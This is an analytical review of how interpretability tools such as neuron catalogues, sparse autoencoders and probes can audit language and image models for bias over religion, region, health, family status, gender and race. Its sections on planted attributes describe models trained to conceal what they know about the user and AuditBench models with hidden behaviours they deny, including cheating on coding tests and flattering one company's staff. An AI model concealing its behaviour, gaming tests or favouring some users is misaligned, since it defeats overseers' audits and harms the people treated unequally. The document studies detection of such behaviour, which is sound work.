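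## Religion, region, health and family status in catalogues of neurons and features

Researchers have found sensitive concepts in inventories of models' neurons and features since at least 2021, and religion, region, health and family status all appear there. Discrimination law covers these attributes unevenly, and audits test them less often than race and sex. Most of this work ends with the inventory, so it is unclear how much an auditor can learn from an entry about what the model will do.

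### Neurons in an image model

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) investigated what individual neurons in CLIP's image-processing half respond to. They looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most, at artificial images optimised to activate it, and at the English words that activated it when rendered as images. In a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer, they judged 76 percent interpretable and another 18 percent mixtures of unrelated but recognisable things.

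About 4 percent of the neurons in this layer track a region of the world. A typical one fires for the region's country names, architecture, clothing and script, the faces of its most common ethnic group, and its location on an unlabelled world map. Other neurons respond to a religion's symbols, buildings and texts. Goh and colleagues also report neurons for age, gender, sexual orientation, mental illness, disability, pregnancy and parenthood.

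Some neurons associate a group of people with something offensive. One responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Another links illegal immigration with Latin America. OpenAI's summary also describes a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

A single neuron might combine two things by accident, so the researchers also compared words across the whole layer. They took the layer's activations for a picture of each word, subtracted the average over 10,000 words, and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52, the highest value they saw for any word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, but only because all the pictures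 show black text on a white background.

The label on a region neuron can mislead. The researchers sorted more than 400 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated a neuron for part of Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Medium activations, which are much more common, depended mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A labeller who saw only the strongest examples would write "African countries", and an auditor reading that label might not realise that the neuron responds mainly to people's appearance in ordinary photographs.

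An inventory of neurons also misses things that the model can recognise. CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers searched for a San Francisco neuron without finding one. They suspect that the activations encode this information in another form, such as a direction across many neurons.

CLIP's neurons can affect its answers. Its finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and Goh and colleagues got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making that neuron fire. They ran no such test for religion or parenthood. They call the sensitive neurons a warning sign but say that having them doesn't necessarily make a network prejudiced. They also suggest that the model could treat parents differently when a child's drawing is visible in the background, a bias that people might overlook.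 An auditor could test for this by comparing the model's output on the same photograph with and without the drawing.

### Millions of features in a language model

In 2024 it was still unclear whether SAEs would work on a large commercial language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In the largest, 65 percent of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

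The inventory included features for bias, both open slurs and subtler forms. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, for example, is different from lying. A model needs some representation of a slur to recognise and refuse it.

They also examined a few easily described features more closely. When one of these fired strongly, its concept was almost always present in the text. It was harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, so these checks could easily have missed absorption.

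### Religion and violence in public dictionaries

Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, used public SAEs to test whether language models associate some religions with violence more than others. They considered religion neglected compared with gender and race, although earlier studies had found models linking "Muslim" with "terrorist". They therefore started with a list of five religions and a bias they already suspected, and used the SAEs to look for that bias inside the models.

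The researchers used nine dictionaries, each with between 16,384 and 131,072 features, from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and the texts that activate each feature. The dictionaries cover five models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-following Gemma-2-9B-IT, and Llama 3.1 8B. For each religion, the researchers put 12 or 13 terms into short sentences such as "This is a church" or "This is the Quran". They did the same with 12 terms for violence, including "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre", and saved the 20 features that fired most strongly on each sentence.

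They then pooled the features for each religion $r$ and counted how many of them, $n_r$, also appeared in the pool for violence. Their index compares this count with the average for the same model:

$$\text{index}_r = 100 \cdot \frac{n_r}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s} n_s}$$

In Gemma-2-2B, Islam shares 45 features with violence. Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism each share 37, and Hinduism shares 36. The average for the five religions is 38.4, so the index for Islam, which is its count as a percentage of that average, is 117.

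In a second analysis, the researchers collected the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features and searched them for 12 words such as "crime", "attack" and "extremist". The table gives both sets of results.

| Model | Features Islam shares with violence | Same count, other four religions | Index for Islam | Texts with crime words, Islam | Highest other religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
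| Gemma-2-2B | 45 | 36–37 | 117 | 2.02% | 1.87% (Christianity, Hinduism) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 122 | 2.98% | 2.77% (Christianity) |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 28 | 24–27 | 110 | 3.46% | 2.65% (Hinduism) |
| GPT-2 Small | 42 | 35–38 | 113 | 6.88% | 7.13% (Hinduism) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10–11 | 109 | 3.23% | 4.44% (Hinduism) |

Islam shares the most features with violence in all five models. If each religion were equally likely to rank first and the models were independent, this would happen about once in 3,000 tries. But three of the models belong to the Gemma 2 family, and all five received the same sentences, so the results are far from independent. The paper reports no significance test.

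The differences are also small. The highest index, 122, represents five extra features, and the index of 109 for Llama represents one more feature than the next religion. Much of the overlap probably has nothing to do with violence, because all the sentences share the same frame. In Gemma-2-9B, each of the other four religions shares exactly 17 features with violence. A comparison with sentences such as "This is a table" would have measured this background overlap. The violence list includes "radical" and "militant", and a list limited to "gun" and "shooting" might rank the religions differently.

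The counts for Gemma-2-9B, the model with the highest index, are inconsistent. The paper reports 18 distinct features for all the religious sentences combined, but 22 features shared between Islam alone and violence. The researchers must have counted at least one of these differently from how they describe it.

The crime words give weaker support. Islam comes first in the three Gemma models, but Hinduism comes first in the other two, and Islam is third in Llama. In Gemma-2-2B, Islam's lead of 0.15 percentage points is only slightly more than one standard error, even if every text counts as an independent observation. The 0.81-point lead in Gemma-2-9B-IT is too large to dismiss in this way, but each feature contributes a batch of texts, so a few features for news about terrorism could produce it.

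Simbeck and Mahran also searched the same texts for place names. Hinduism and Buddhism appeared most often with Asia, and Islam with the Middle East. Europe and North America came up often for every religion, which the researchers attribute to a Western focus in the media. The word lists also affect these totals. For example, "Georgia" counts for both Europe and Asia, although in American texts it often means the US state.

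In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test findings like these against explicit alternative explanations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found statistically significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. For the religion study, an obvious alternative is that the sentence frames and word lists account for the ranking. Running the same sentences through a network with random weights would be another useful check.

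Simbeck and Mahran suggest that a recommender system could inherit the link between Islam and violence without ever producing an openly biased sentence. This is a good hypothesis for a matched-pair test, but they did not test any model output, so their data do not show whether any of the five models treats Muslims differently.

### Do internal associations predict behaviour?

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares an internal bias score with measures of model behaviour. Its method, BiasLens, measures whether a model associates a target concept, such as "doctor", more closely with one of two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female", than with the other.

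To find the direction for "doctor", GPT-4o writes sentences about doctors, and a probe at each layer learns to separate them from random web text. The researchers then feed the model a neutral sentence and steer each layer along its probe's direction until the probe is 99.9 percent confident that the concept is present. They pass the final activations before and after steering through an SAE, scale both results to a common length, and subtract one from the other. The difference is the concept vector $c$, and the bias score is

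$$S = \left|\cos(c_{\text{target}}, c_1) - \cos(c_{\text{target}}, c_2)\right|$$

If "doctor" has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with "male" and 0.45 with "female", the score is 0.15. People don't have to write test cases for this method, but they still have to name all three concepts.

In the abstract, the researchers report a correlation above 0.85 with established bias measures. To compare internal scores with behaviour, they had three language models classify restaurant and film reviews as positive or negative. The targets were six topics, including food and service, and the references were positive and negative sentiment. They ranked the topics by internal score and by four behavioural measures, then computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

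| Behavioural measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in classification quality between reviews with and without the topic | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in how often the model recognises positive reviews | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Change in prediction when only the sentiment words change | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Gap in the overall distribution of predictions | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

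The twelve correlations average 0.43. With only six topics, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.89, positive or negative, about 3 percent of the time. Five of the twelve reach that level, but one of those has the wrong sign. The paper's text also gives two of the values as 0.43 and 0.60, while its table lists them as 0.14 and 0.89.

In the method's defence, the behavioural measures conflict with one another on Llama, so no single score could match them all. The researchers also compared BiasLens with two tests of gender bias in occupations. It correlated at 0.42 to 0.79 with a test based on sentence embeddings, which is also an internal measure. The correlation was weaker, at 0.15 to 0.49, with a test closer to behaviour, which uses the probability the model assigns to sentences such as "She is a doctor". Neither test involves a decision about a person.

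Gao and colleagues applied BiasLens to concepts that audits rarely cover. In Gemma 2 2B, the contrast between public and private insurance scored highest of five contrasts for "surgery" (0.113) and "cancer" (0.086). The contrast between rich and poor scored highest for "mental illness" (0.086). These scores compare directions inside the model, not diagnoses, so they don't test the abstract's claim that a patient's insurance can cause biased diagnostic assessments. Because the score is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether "surgery" is closer to public or private insurance.

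A low score also does not rule out discrimination. The contrast between white and black scored 0.0008 for "pain", the lowest value, so an auditor who tested only high-scoring pairs would skip it. Yet Gao and colleagues cite studies in which other language models gave inaccurate medical advice when the prompt mentioned a patient's race.

### Health and family status

Outside hospital data, the evidence from inside models is thinner on health and family status than on religion.

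The mental illness neuron in CLIP is the best described. It responds most to words about distress ("depression", "lonely") and treatment ("therapy", "disorder") and to insults ("psycho"), and more weakly to pictures of drugs and of sad or stressed faces. Exercise, sports and concerts reduce its activation. A photograph of someone who just looks unhappy can activate it, so the label "mental illness" covers both a medical condition and a mood. An auditor would need separate matched pairs to test each.

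Goh and colleagues say much less about disability and pregnancy, reporting only that individual neurons appear to be closely linked to each. The parenthood neuron responds to children, toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom" and "dad". The researchers sorted images by activation strength for mental illness but not for disability, pregnancy or parenthood, so it is hard to say how those three neurons respond to ordinary photographs.

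Family status also appears in a small experiment on text. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained an eight-layer language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot, and then trained an SAE on each layer. They wrote 665 short prompts, labelled them for 11 concepts including family, marriage, class and gender, and looked for features that fired more often when a concept was present. The number of selective features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh, and gender and kinship were the most prominent themes.

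Most of these features were poor detectors. Their mean average precision was between 0.22 and 0.27 in each layer, where a score of 1 means that a feature ranks every prompt with the concept above every prompt without it. A few features exceeded 0.55. The prompts also tie family to gender. For example, "his wife" counts as marriage, male and female. The same problem would arise with job applications, where a feature for parental leave may partly track the applicant's sex. Matched pairs of applications, in which a man and a woman mention the same leave, can separate the two.

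The model trained on novels makes no decisions about people, and the researchers judged CLIP's pregnancy, disability and parenthood neurons only by what activates them. This work gives auditors attributes to test and, at least for parenthood, a specific cue, but it does not show that any deployed system penalises parents or people with disabilities.

### Are single neurons readable in language models?

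CLIP's neurons were useful as a catalogue because people could interpret most of them. Early results for language models were much worse. In 2023, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. SAEs became popular largely as a way to separate these concepts.

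In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and had contributed to the CLIP study, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. He says these figures depend on the choice of thresholds. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to offshoots that neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

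The two explanations have different implications for a neuron that responds to both terrorism and Islam. If networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space, the combination could be an accident with no effect on how the model treats Muslims. If the concepts a neuron responds to are usually related, the combination more likely reflects an association in the training data, as the cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP also suggests. But a neuron can count as clean under Cammarata's definition and still encode a stereotype. For example, a terrorism neuron that also responds, less strongly, to mosques has one main function and a related secondary one, and a fairness auditor would be looking for that secondary response.

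In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy for an auditor's purposes, because an auditor also needs a description such as "Islam" to distinguish texts about religion from texts about Arab countries, and random text seldom tests that. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

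*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. In a language model, each neuron adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" when a prompt concerns either who wrote the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automatic label, based on the texts that activate it, does not include the name. An auditor who read only those texts could easily mistake the neuron for one about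 Christianity.

Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons as practical tools. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. The auditor's task resembles the search for unlisted attributes, since the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for.

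Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the figure Tigges and colleagues reported for their one model. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 to 22 percent as the models grew, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features per token, though it covered only one layer. The post doesn't test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job.

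Some attributes may also have no neuron of their own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks individual neurons are probably free of superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream. If so, a probe on the residual stream could detect an attribute missing from the neuron catalogue, much as CLIP recognises San Francisco without a San Francisco neuron. Testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether these methods work on commercial models with unpublished designs.

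Reading neurons directly removes one source of error, because no second network's sparsity penalty can distort the inventory. But general neurons can still fail to fire. In CLIP, the neuron for the United States generally doesn't respond to places covered by a separate West Coast neuron, which looks much like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs. Small groups are also a problem. Cammarata found that networks with less room form coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds. Some versions of CLIP have no neuron for the United Kingdom, which seems to be included in the one for Europe. A small religious minority could share a neuron with a much larger group in the same way, and the catalogue would probably name only the larger group.

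## Tests in which researchers planted the hidden attribute

An auditor who finds nothing about disability in a whole catalogue of features can't tell whether the model doesn't use disability or the catalogue is incomplete. Nobody has a full list of the attributes an ordinary model uses, so the share that a tool finds can't be measured. Researchers can instead train a model to use an attribute they choose, then check whether a tool detects it. Because they know the right answer, they can count hits and misses. They can also count false alarms by running the tool on a copy of the model without the planted attribute. Some researchers have tested black-box audits this way, and the same method can test whether an auditor learns anything from activations that they couldn't learn from outputs.

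### Male professors and female nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, planted gender by choosing which examples to train on. They selected only the male professors and female nurses from a collection of short professional biographies. A classifier could therefore match the training labels perfectly by using either profession or gender. To see which one a classifier had learned to use, the researchers tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

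For each of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, they averaged one layer's activations over each biography and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. Both classifiers learned mostly gender. The Pythia classifier identified the profession correctly 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, but its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87 percent of the time. These figures imply that it classified about 99 percent of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

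The researchers then looked for the SAE features that each classifier relied on. Let $m$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession, so that a higher $m$ means a worse answer. The effect of ablating feature $i$ on a biography $x$ is

$$E_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \approx -f_i \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Computing the exact value takes a separate run of the model for every feature, but the approximation needs only the slope of $m$, which one backward pass gives for many features at once. If a feature has strength 2 and the slope is −0.3, ablating it should raise $m$ by about 0.6, so the classifier was relying on it. To make the approximation more accurate, the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength. The resulting list of features is based on an estimate of how much the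 classifier uses each one, rather than on correlation.

The method picked out 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers read the texts that activate each feature and judged whether the feature was related to being a professor or a nurse. For example, they kept a feature that fires on nursing words such as "RN", and rejected one that fires on female-related words in women's biographies and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They rejected and ablated 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features. Finally, they refitted the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses. The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. The gender columns show how often the answers lined up with gender, where 50 means no relationship.

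| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Rejected features ablated | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Rejected features ablated, then refitted | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
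| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After refitting, both classifiers performed about as well as the ones trained on balanced data, although their own training data included no female professors or male nurses. Ablating the same number of random features had no effect. These results are evidence for all three claims: the features represent gender, removing them changes the decisions, and the disparity between groups nearly disappears. However, the researchers chose the Gemma layer where the original classifier did worst on the balanced data, to leave the most room for improvement.

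### Discovering gender or confirming it?

Marks and colleagues present this as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing in advance what they are. The procedure does allow this, because the reader only has to decide which features concern the job and then removes the rest, whether they represent gender, caste or an interest in sailing.

But the people who read the features had planted gender themselves, and the paper reports no trial with a reader who didn't know what had been planted. Gender was also easy to spot. Many of the features in the Pythia classifier detect gendered pronouns or names, so an auditor who counted words in the two classes would have noticed "he" and "she" immediately. The test is convincing evidence that a reader can remove an attribute through its features, but much weaker evidence that a reader would discover an attribute nobody had thought of.

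Relevance was also unusually easy to judge in these tests, because hardly anyone would argue that a pronoun bears on whether someone is a nurse. A feature for gaps in employment is harder to judge, because a gap may be evidence about a loan applicant's income and may equally result from an illness or parental leave. Whoever reads the features would have to decide which of these the lender may consider, since that can't be determined from the activations.

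The same experiment also tested a method that doesn't use an SAE. The researchers chose 20 words connected with the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and gave a classifier only each biography's similarity to each word. The classifier got 83 percent of professions right with Pythia and 90 percent with Gemma. With Gemma, this was more accurate than ablation alone, but not than ablation with refitting. Listing the permitted grounds in this way also excludes attributes that nobody thought of, but an auditor can't use it to find out which attribute the original classifier was using.

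Neurons worked poorly in the biographies test. The researchers gave up on interpreting them because they could make sense of essentially none, and the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to predict the profession. Several groups reported in late 2026 that most neurons can be interpreted. Repeating the test with those groups' neuron descriptions would be a good check on how useful the descriptions are.

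### Chat models that hide what they know about the user

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted an attribute that the conversation never states, which makes it harder to find than gender in a biography, where nearly every sentence mentions it. They fine-tuned two versions of the chat model Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about matters such as health and clothing, one with answers suited to a woman and the other with answers suited to a man. Asked about daily iron intake, for instance, the first recommends 18 mg and the second 8 mg. Further examples taught both versions to decline when users ask what their own gender is. On two-choice questions whose answer depends on gender, the trained models did about as well as the original model did when the researchers told it the user's gender, so they clearly use the attribute.

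A smaller language model played the auditor. It had to guess "male" or "female", so chance is 50 percent. To give it SAE evidence, the researchers recorded the features that fire on the user's first-person pronouns and ranked them by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log \frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on those words and $d_f$ is how often it fires in general text. A feature with activation 10 that fires on half of all tokens scores 6.9, while one with activation 2 that fires on one token in 10,000 scores 18.4. The ranking therefore favours features that are unusual in ordinary text.

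The researchers also tried the logit lens, which treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one and lists the words the model would predict from them. In the output-only methods, the model continues a text someone else began instead of answering a question. The ordinary questions covered topics like posture at a desk, and the direct ones asked for the user's gender. The figures are the percentage of correct guesses.

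| Evidence given to the auditor | Ordinary questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 52 | 50 |
| With logit lens words | 68 | 66 |
| With SAE feature labels | 85 | 87 |
| With the best output-only methods | not tested | 95–98 |

The SAE labels clearly helped the auditor. With labels taken in the same way from the original model, the auditor stayed at 50 percent, so the information came from the planted knowledge. But an auditor without access to activations did better on the only questions where the researchers compared the two.

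Both kinds of method had help that a real auditor wouldn't have. The output-only methods involved asking about gender by name, and their success depended heavily on wording. In trials on separate questions, ten wordings of one method scored between 45 and 88 percent, and the researchers kept the best. The researchers also knew the answers when they tuned the settings of the internal methods. When using SAEs, the auditor first reviewed the 200 highest-ranked features and kept only those connected with gender.

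*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tested the same gender models and found that the SAE method did no better than chance without that last filtering step. The auditor knew the answer was either male or female but still couldn't pick it out from the unfiltered labels. An auditor looking for an unknown attribute has no such filter to apply.

Even with the filter, their SAE method averaged 72 percent. On direct questions it scored only 58 percent, compared with the 87 percent Cywiński and colleagues had reported. The two studies used different layers and dictionaries, and the later one gave its auditor 20 labels per question instead of 200 and withheld the model's replies. Such choices may therefore explain much of a poor result for SAEs on this task.

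Balasubramanian and Feizi's own tool, HARP, does without a trained dictionary. It gives a language-model agent a database of 26 million activations stored with the text they came from, along with a few operations for averaging and subtracting them. For the gender test, the researchers give the agent the concept "gender". It writes pairs of contrasting sentences, collects their activations, and computes the direction

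$$u = \frac{\bar{v}_{+} - \bar{v}_{-}}{\lVert \bar{v}_{+} - \bar{v}_{-} \rVert}$$

from the average for each side, $\bar{v}_{+}$ and $\bar{v}_{-}$. The guess depends on whether fine-tuning moved the model's activations towards one end of this direction or the other. HARP was right 94 percent of the time. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, managed 91 percent, and its training had included gender classification. HARP's method here is close to an ordinary probe with training sentences made up on the spot, and like a probe it needs someone to name the attribute.

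Two of their other tests come closer to an auditor's problem because nobody tells the tool the answer. In one, each model gave hints about a secret word, and the tool had to identify the word from a single activation. When closely related guesses counted as correct, the oracle scored 80 percent, HARP 73 percent and the SAE 51 percent. In the other, each tool had to name the five main concepts in the average activation of a passage, and HARP's coverage of the passage was 1.9 times the SAE's.

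This counts against Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are most useful when nobody can name the concept in advance. It isn't decisive, because this test used a general SAE, while Movva and colleagues train a small one on the texts under study. HARP had a similar weakness, missing the subject of congressional bills until the researchers added some legal documents to its database. And the main topic of a passage is far easier to detect than a faint sign of religion in a job application.

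### Benchmarks of auditing tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a larger scale. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An auditing agent then questioned each model with one extra tool at a time and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess matched.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with conversation alone. The three best tools, which generate large batches of varied inputs and return the model's continuations, raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. None of the three uses activations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. No tool added more than about 2 percentage points on the group hardest to audit.

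SAEs helped with one behaviour, a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation. In one set of models, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs through conversation and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it to AI governance. However, the agent found it in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with two of the output-only tools. In another case, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Human auditors could make the same mistake with a long list of labels.

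None of the 14 behaviours involves a protected attribute. In the closest case, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. This has the form of discrimination because the treatment depends on who the person is. No tool that reads the model's internals helped to find it. A tool that samples simulated users from the model found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because those users repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic.

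The SAE tool may have failed partly because it read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts. If none of them came from an Anthropic employee, a feature for Anthropic employees would probably not fire. An auditor of a lending model should therefore record features on enough real applications to include small groups. The output-only tool may not work as well on a lending model either. It succeeded in this test because the planted training data was full of Anthropic researchers, and a model that learned a bias from years of lending records might not show it as readily in its outputs.

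In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases that look much more like discrimination. One of their medical models favours diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third favours low doses for Asian patients. For each bias they wrote cases with and without the attribute, so a successful model gives the biased answer often in cases with the attribute and rarely in cases without it. An auditing agent then tried to find each bias, and its success varied with how well the model had kept the original model's abilities and natural style.

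This dependence on training affects every score in this line of work. Across 19 small models with planted quirks, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage from training can therefore make an internal tool look worse than it is. Cywiński's group had the opposite problem in an earlier draft. They trained models on the secrets without mixing in unrelated conversations, which left traces of the secret throughout the activations and made internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They trained their published models on ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret material.

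### One strong attribute that the auditor already knows

Gender is about the easiest attribute to find with an SAE. It appears constantly in text, so any large dictionary will have features for it, and every labeller will recognise them. SAEs recover rare concepts last, so success with gender is weak evidence that they would reveal caste or a small religion. Wang and colleagues added age and race, but these, like gender, are already on the usual lists of grounds for discrimination. In a fairer test, researchers would plant an attribute such as a regional dialect or a history of illness, and give the auditor no hint about what kind to look for.

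Each of these models also has only one planted attribute, and the auditor knows there is something to find. A real model may use a dozen attributes weakly, or none. AuditBench's scoring does not penalize the nine wrong guesses that can accompany a right one, but a fairness auditor would have to write and run matched pairs for all ten. Including models with no planted attribute would show how often a tool produces false leads.

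Planted attributes are strong, too. In the biographies, gender predicted the training label every time, whereas an unlisted attribute in a real loan decision may shift the odds by a few points. Wang and colleagues use a technique that could produce weaker cases. They mix the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

$$W = (1 - q)\, W_{\text{original}} + q\, W_{\text{biased}}$$

At $q = 1$ the model has the full bias, and at $q = 0$ it has none. The researchers adjust $q$ to preserve the model's other abilities. An auditor could also lower $q$ step by step and record the values at which the SAE stops finding the attribute and matched pairs stop detecting a difference. If the SAE fails at a higher $q$ than matched pairs do, it will miss biases that an ordinary audit would catch once somebody thought to test for them.

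Mixing weights wouldn't make a planted bias resemble one that a model picked up gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) planted no bias, and its SAE search missed race in mortgage lending even though steering showed that race could affect the model's decisions.

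## Clinical notes: a feature for Black patients that also fired on cocaine and prison

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for racial associations that language models had learned without anyone planting them. They studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter instruction-following versions of Gemma 2, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features on each model's middle layer. The texts were discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They came from MIMIC-III, a research database of records from a Boston hospital.

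The researchers started their search with race, a listed attribute. They fitted a probe to predict whether the patient had reported being Black or white. As in Movva and colleagues' method, the probe gives most SAE features a weight of zero. In both models, the feature with the largest weight fires on terms such as "African American".

By itself, this feature separated Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mention race, which suggests the feature picks up more than explicit mentions, but the AUC alone can't show this. If one patient in ten were Black and every mention of race referred to a Black patient, 43 percent of Black patients' summaries would mention race. A feature that fired only on those mentions would have an AUC of just over 0.71.

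Some of the passages that activate the feature concern preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. Others concern cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where it fired on a patient once jailed for armed robbery. These are the strongest examples, so they don't show how often the feature fires on such topics. A feature's activation on a word also depends on the words before it, so "cocaine" may activate this one partly because the summary has already called the patient Black. Checking the feature on summaries that mention cocaine but not race would test this.

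The association may come from the notes or from the model. ClinicalBERT is a smaller language model trained on notes from the same database, and *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) attributes most of ClinicalBERT's demographic bias to amplification inside the model. The Gemma SAEs are general-purpose, so their features existed before anyone ran a discharge summary through them.

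The passages suggest attributes that were not on the auditor's original list, such as a criminal record and past drug use. Either could affect how a model assesses a patient of any race. The probe's other top features suggest more candidates, including family relationships and terms related to dementia.

### Steering the feature

To see whether the feature can affect a model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace used 500 accounts of hospital stays. The prompt asked for the patient's race, then for a yes or no on whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and then for the reasoning. They raised the strength $f_r$ of the chosen feature to

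$$f_r' = f_r + \alpha f_{\max}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the strongest activation of any feature on that input and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. They did the same with a feature for white patients.

| Feature steered | Model | Outputs naming that race | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2B | 100% | +51 points |
| Black | 9B | 78% | +80 points |
| White | 2B | 80% | −1 point |
| White | 9B | 100% | +9 points |

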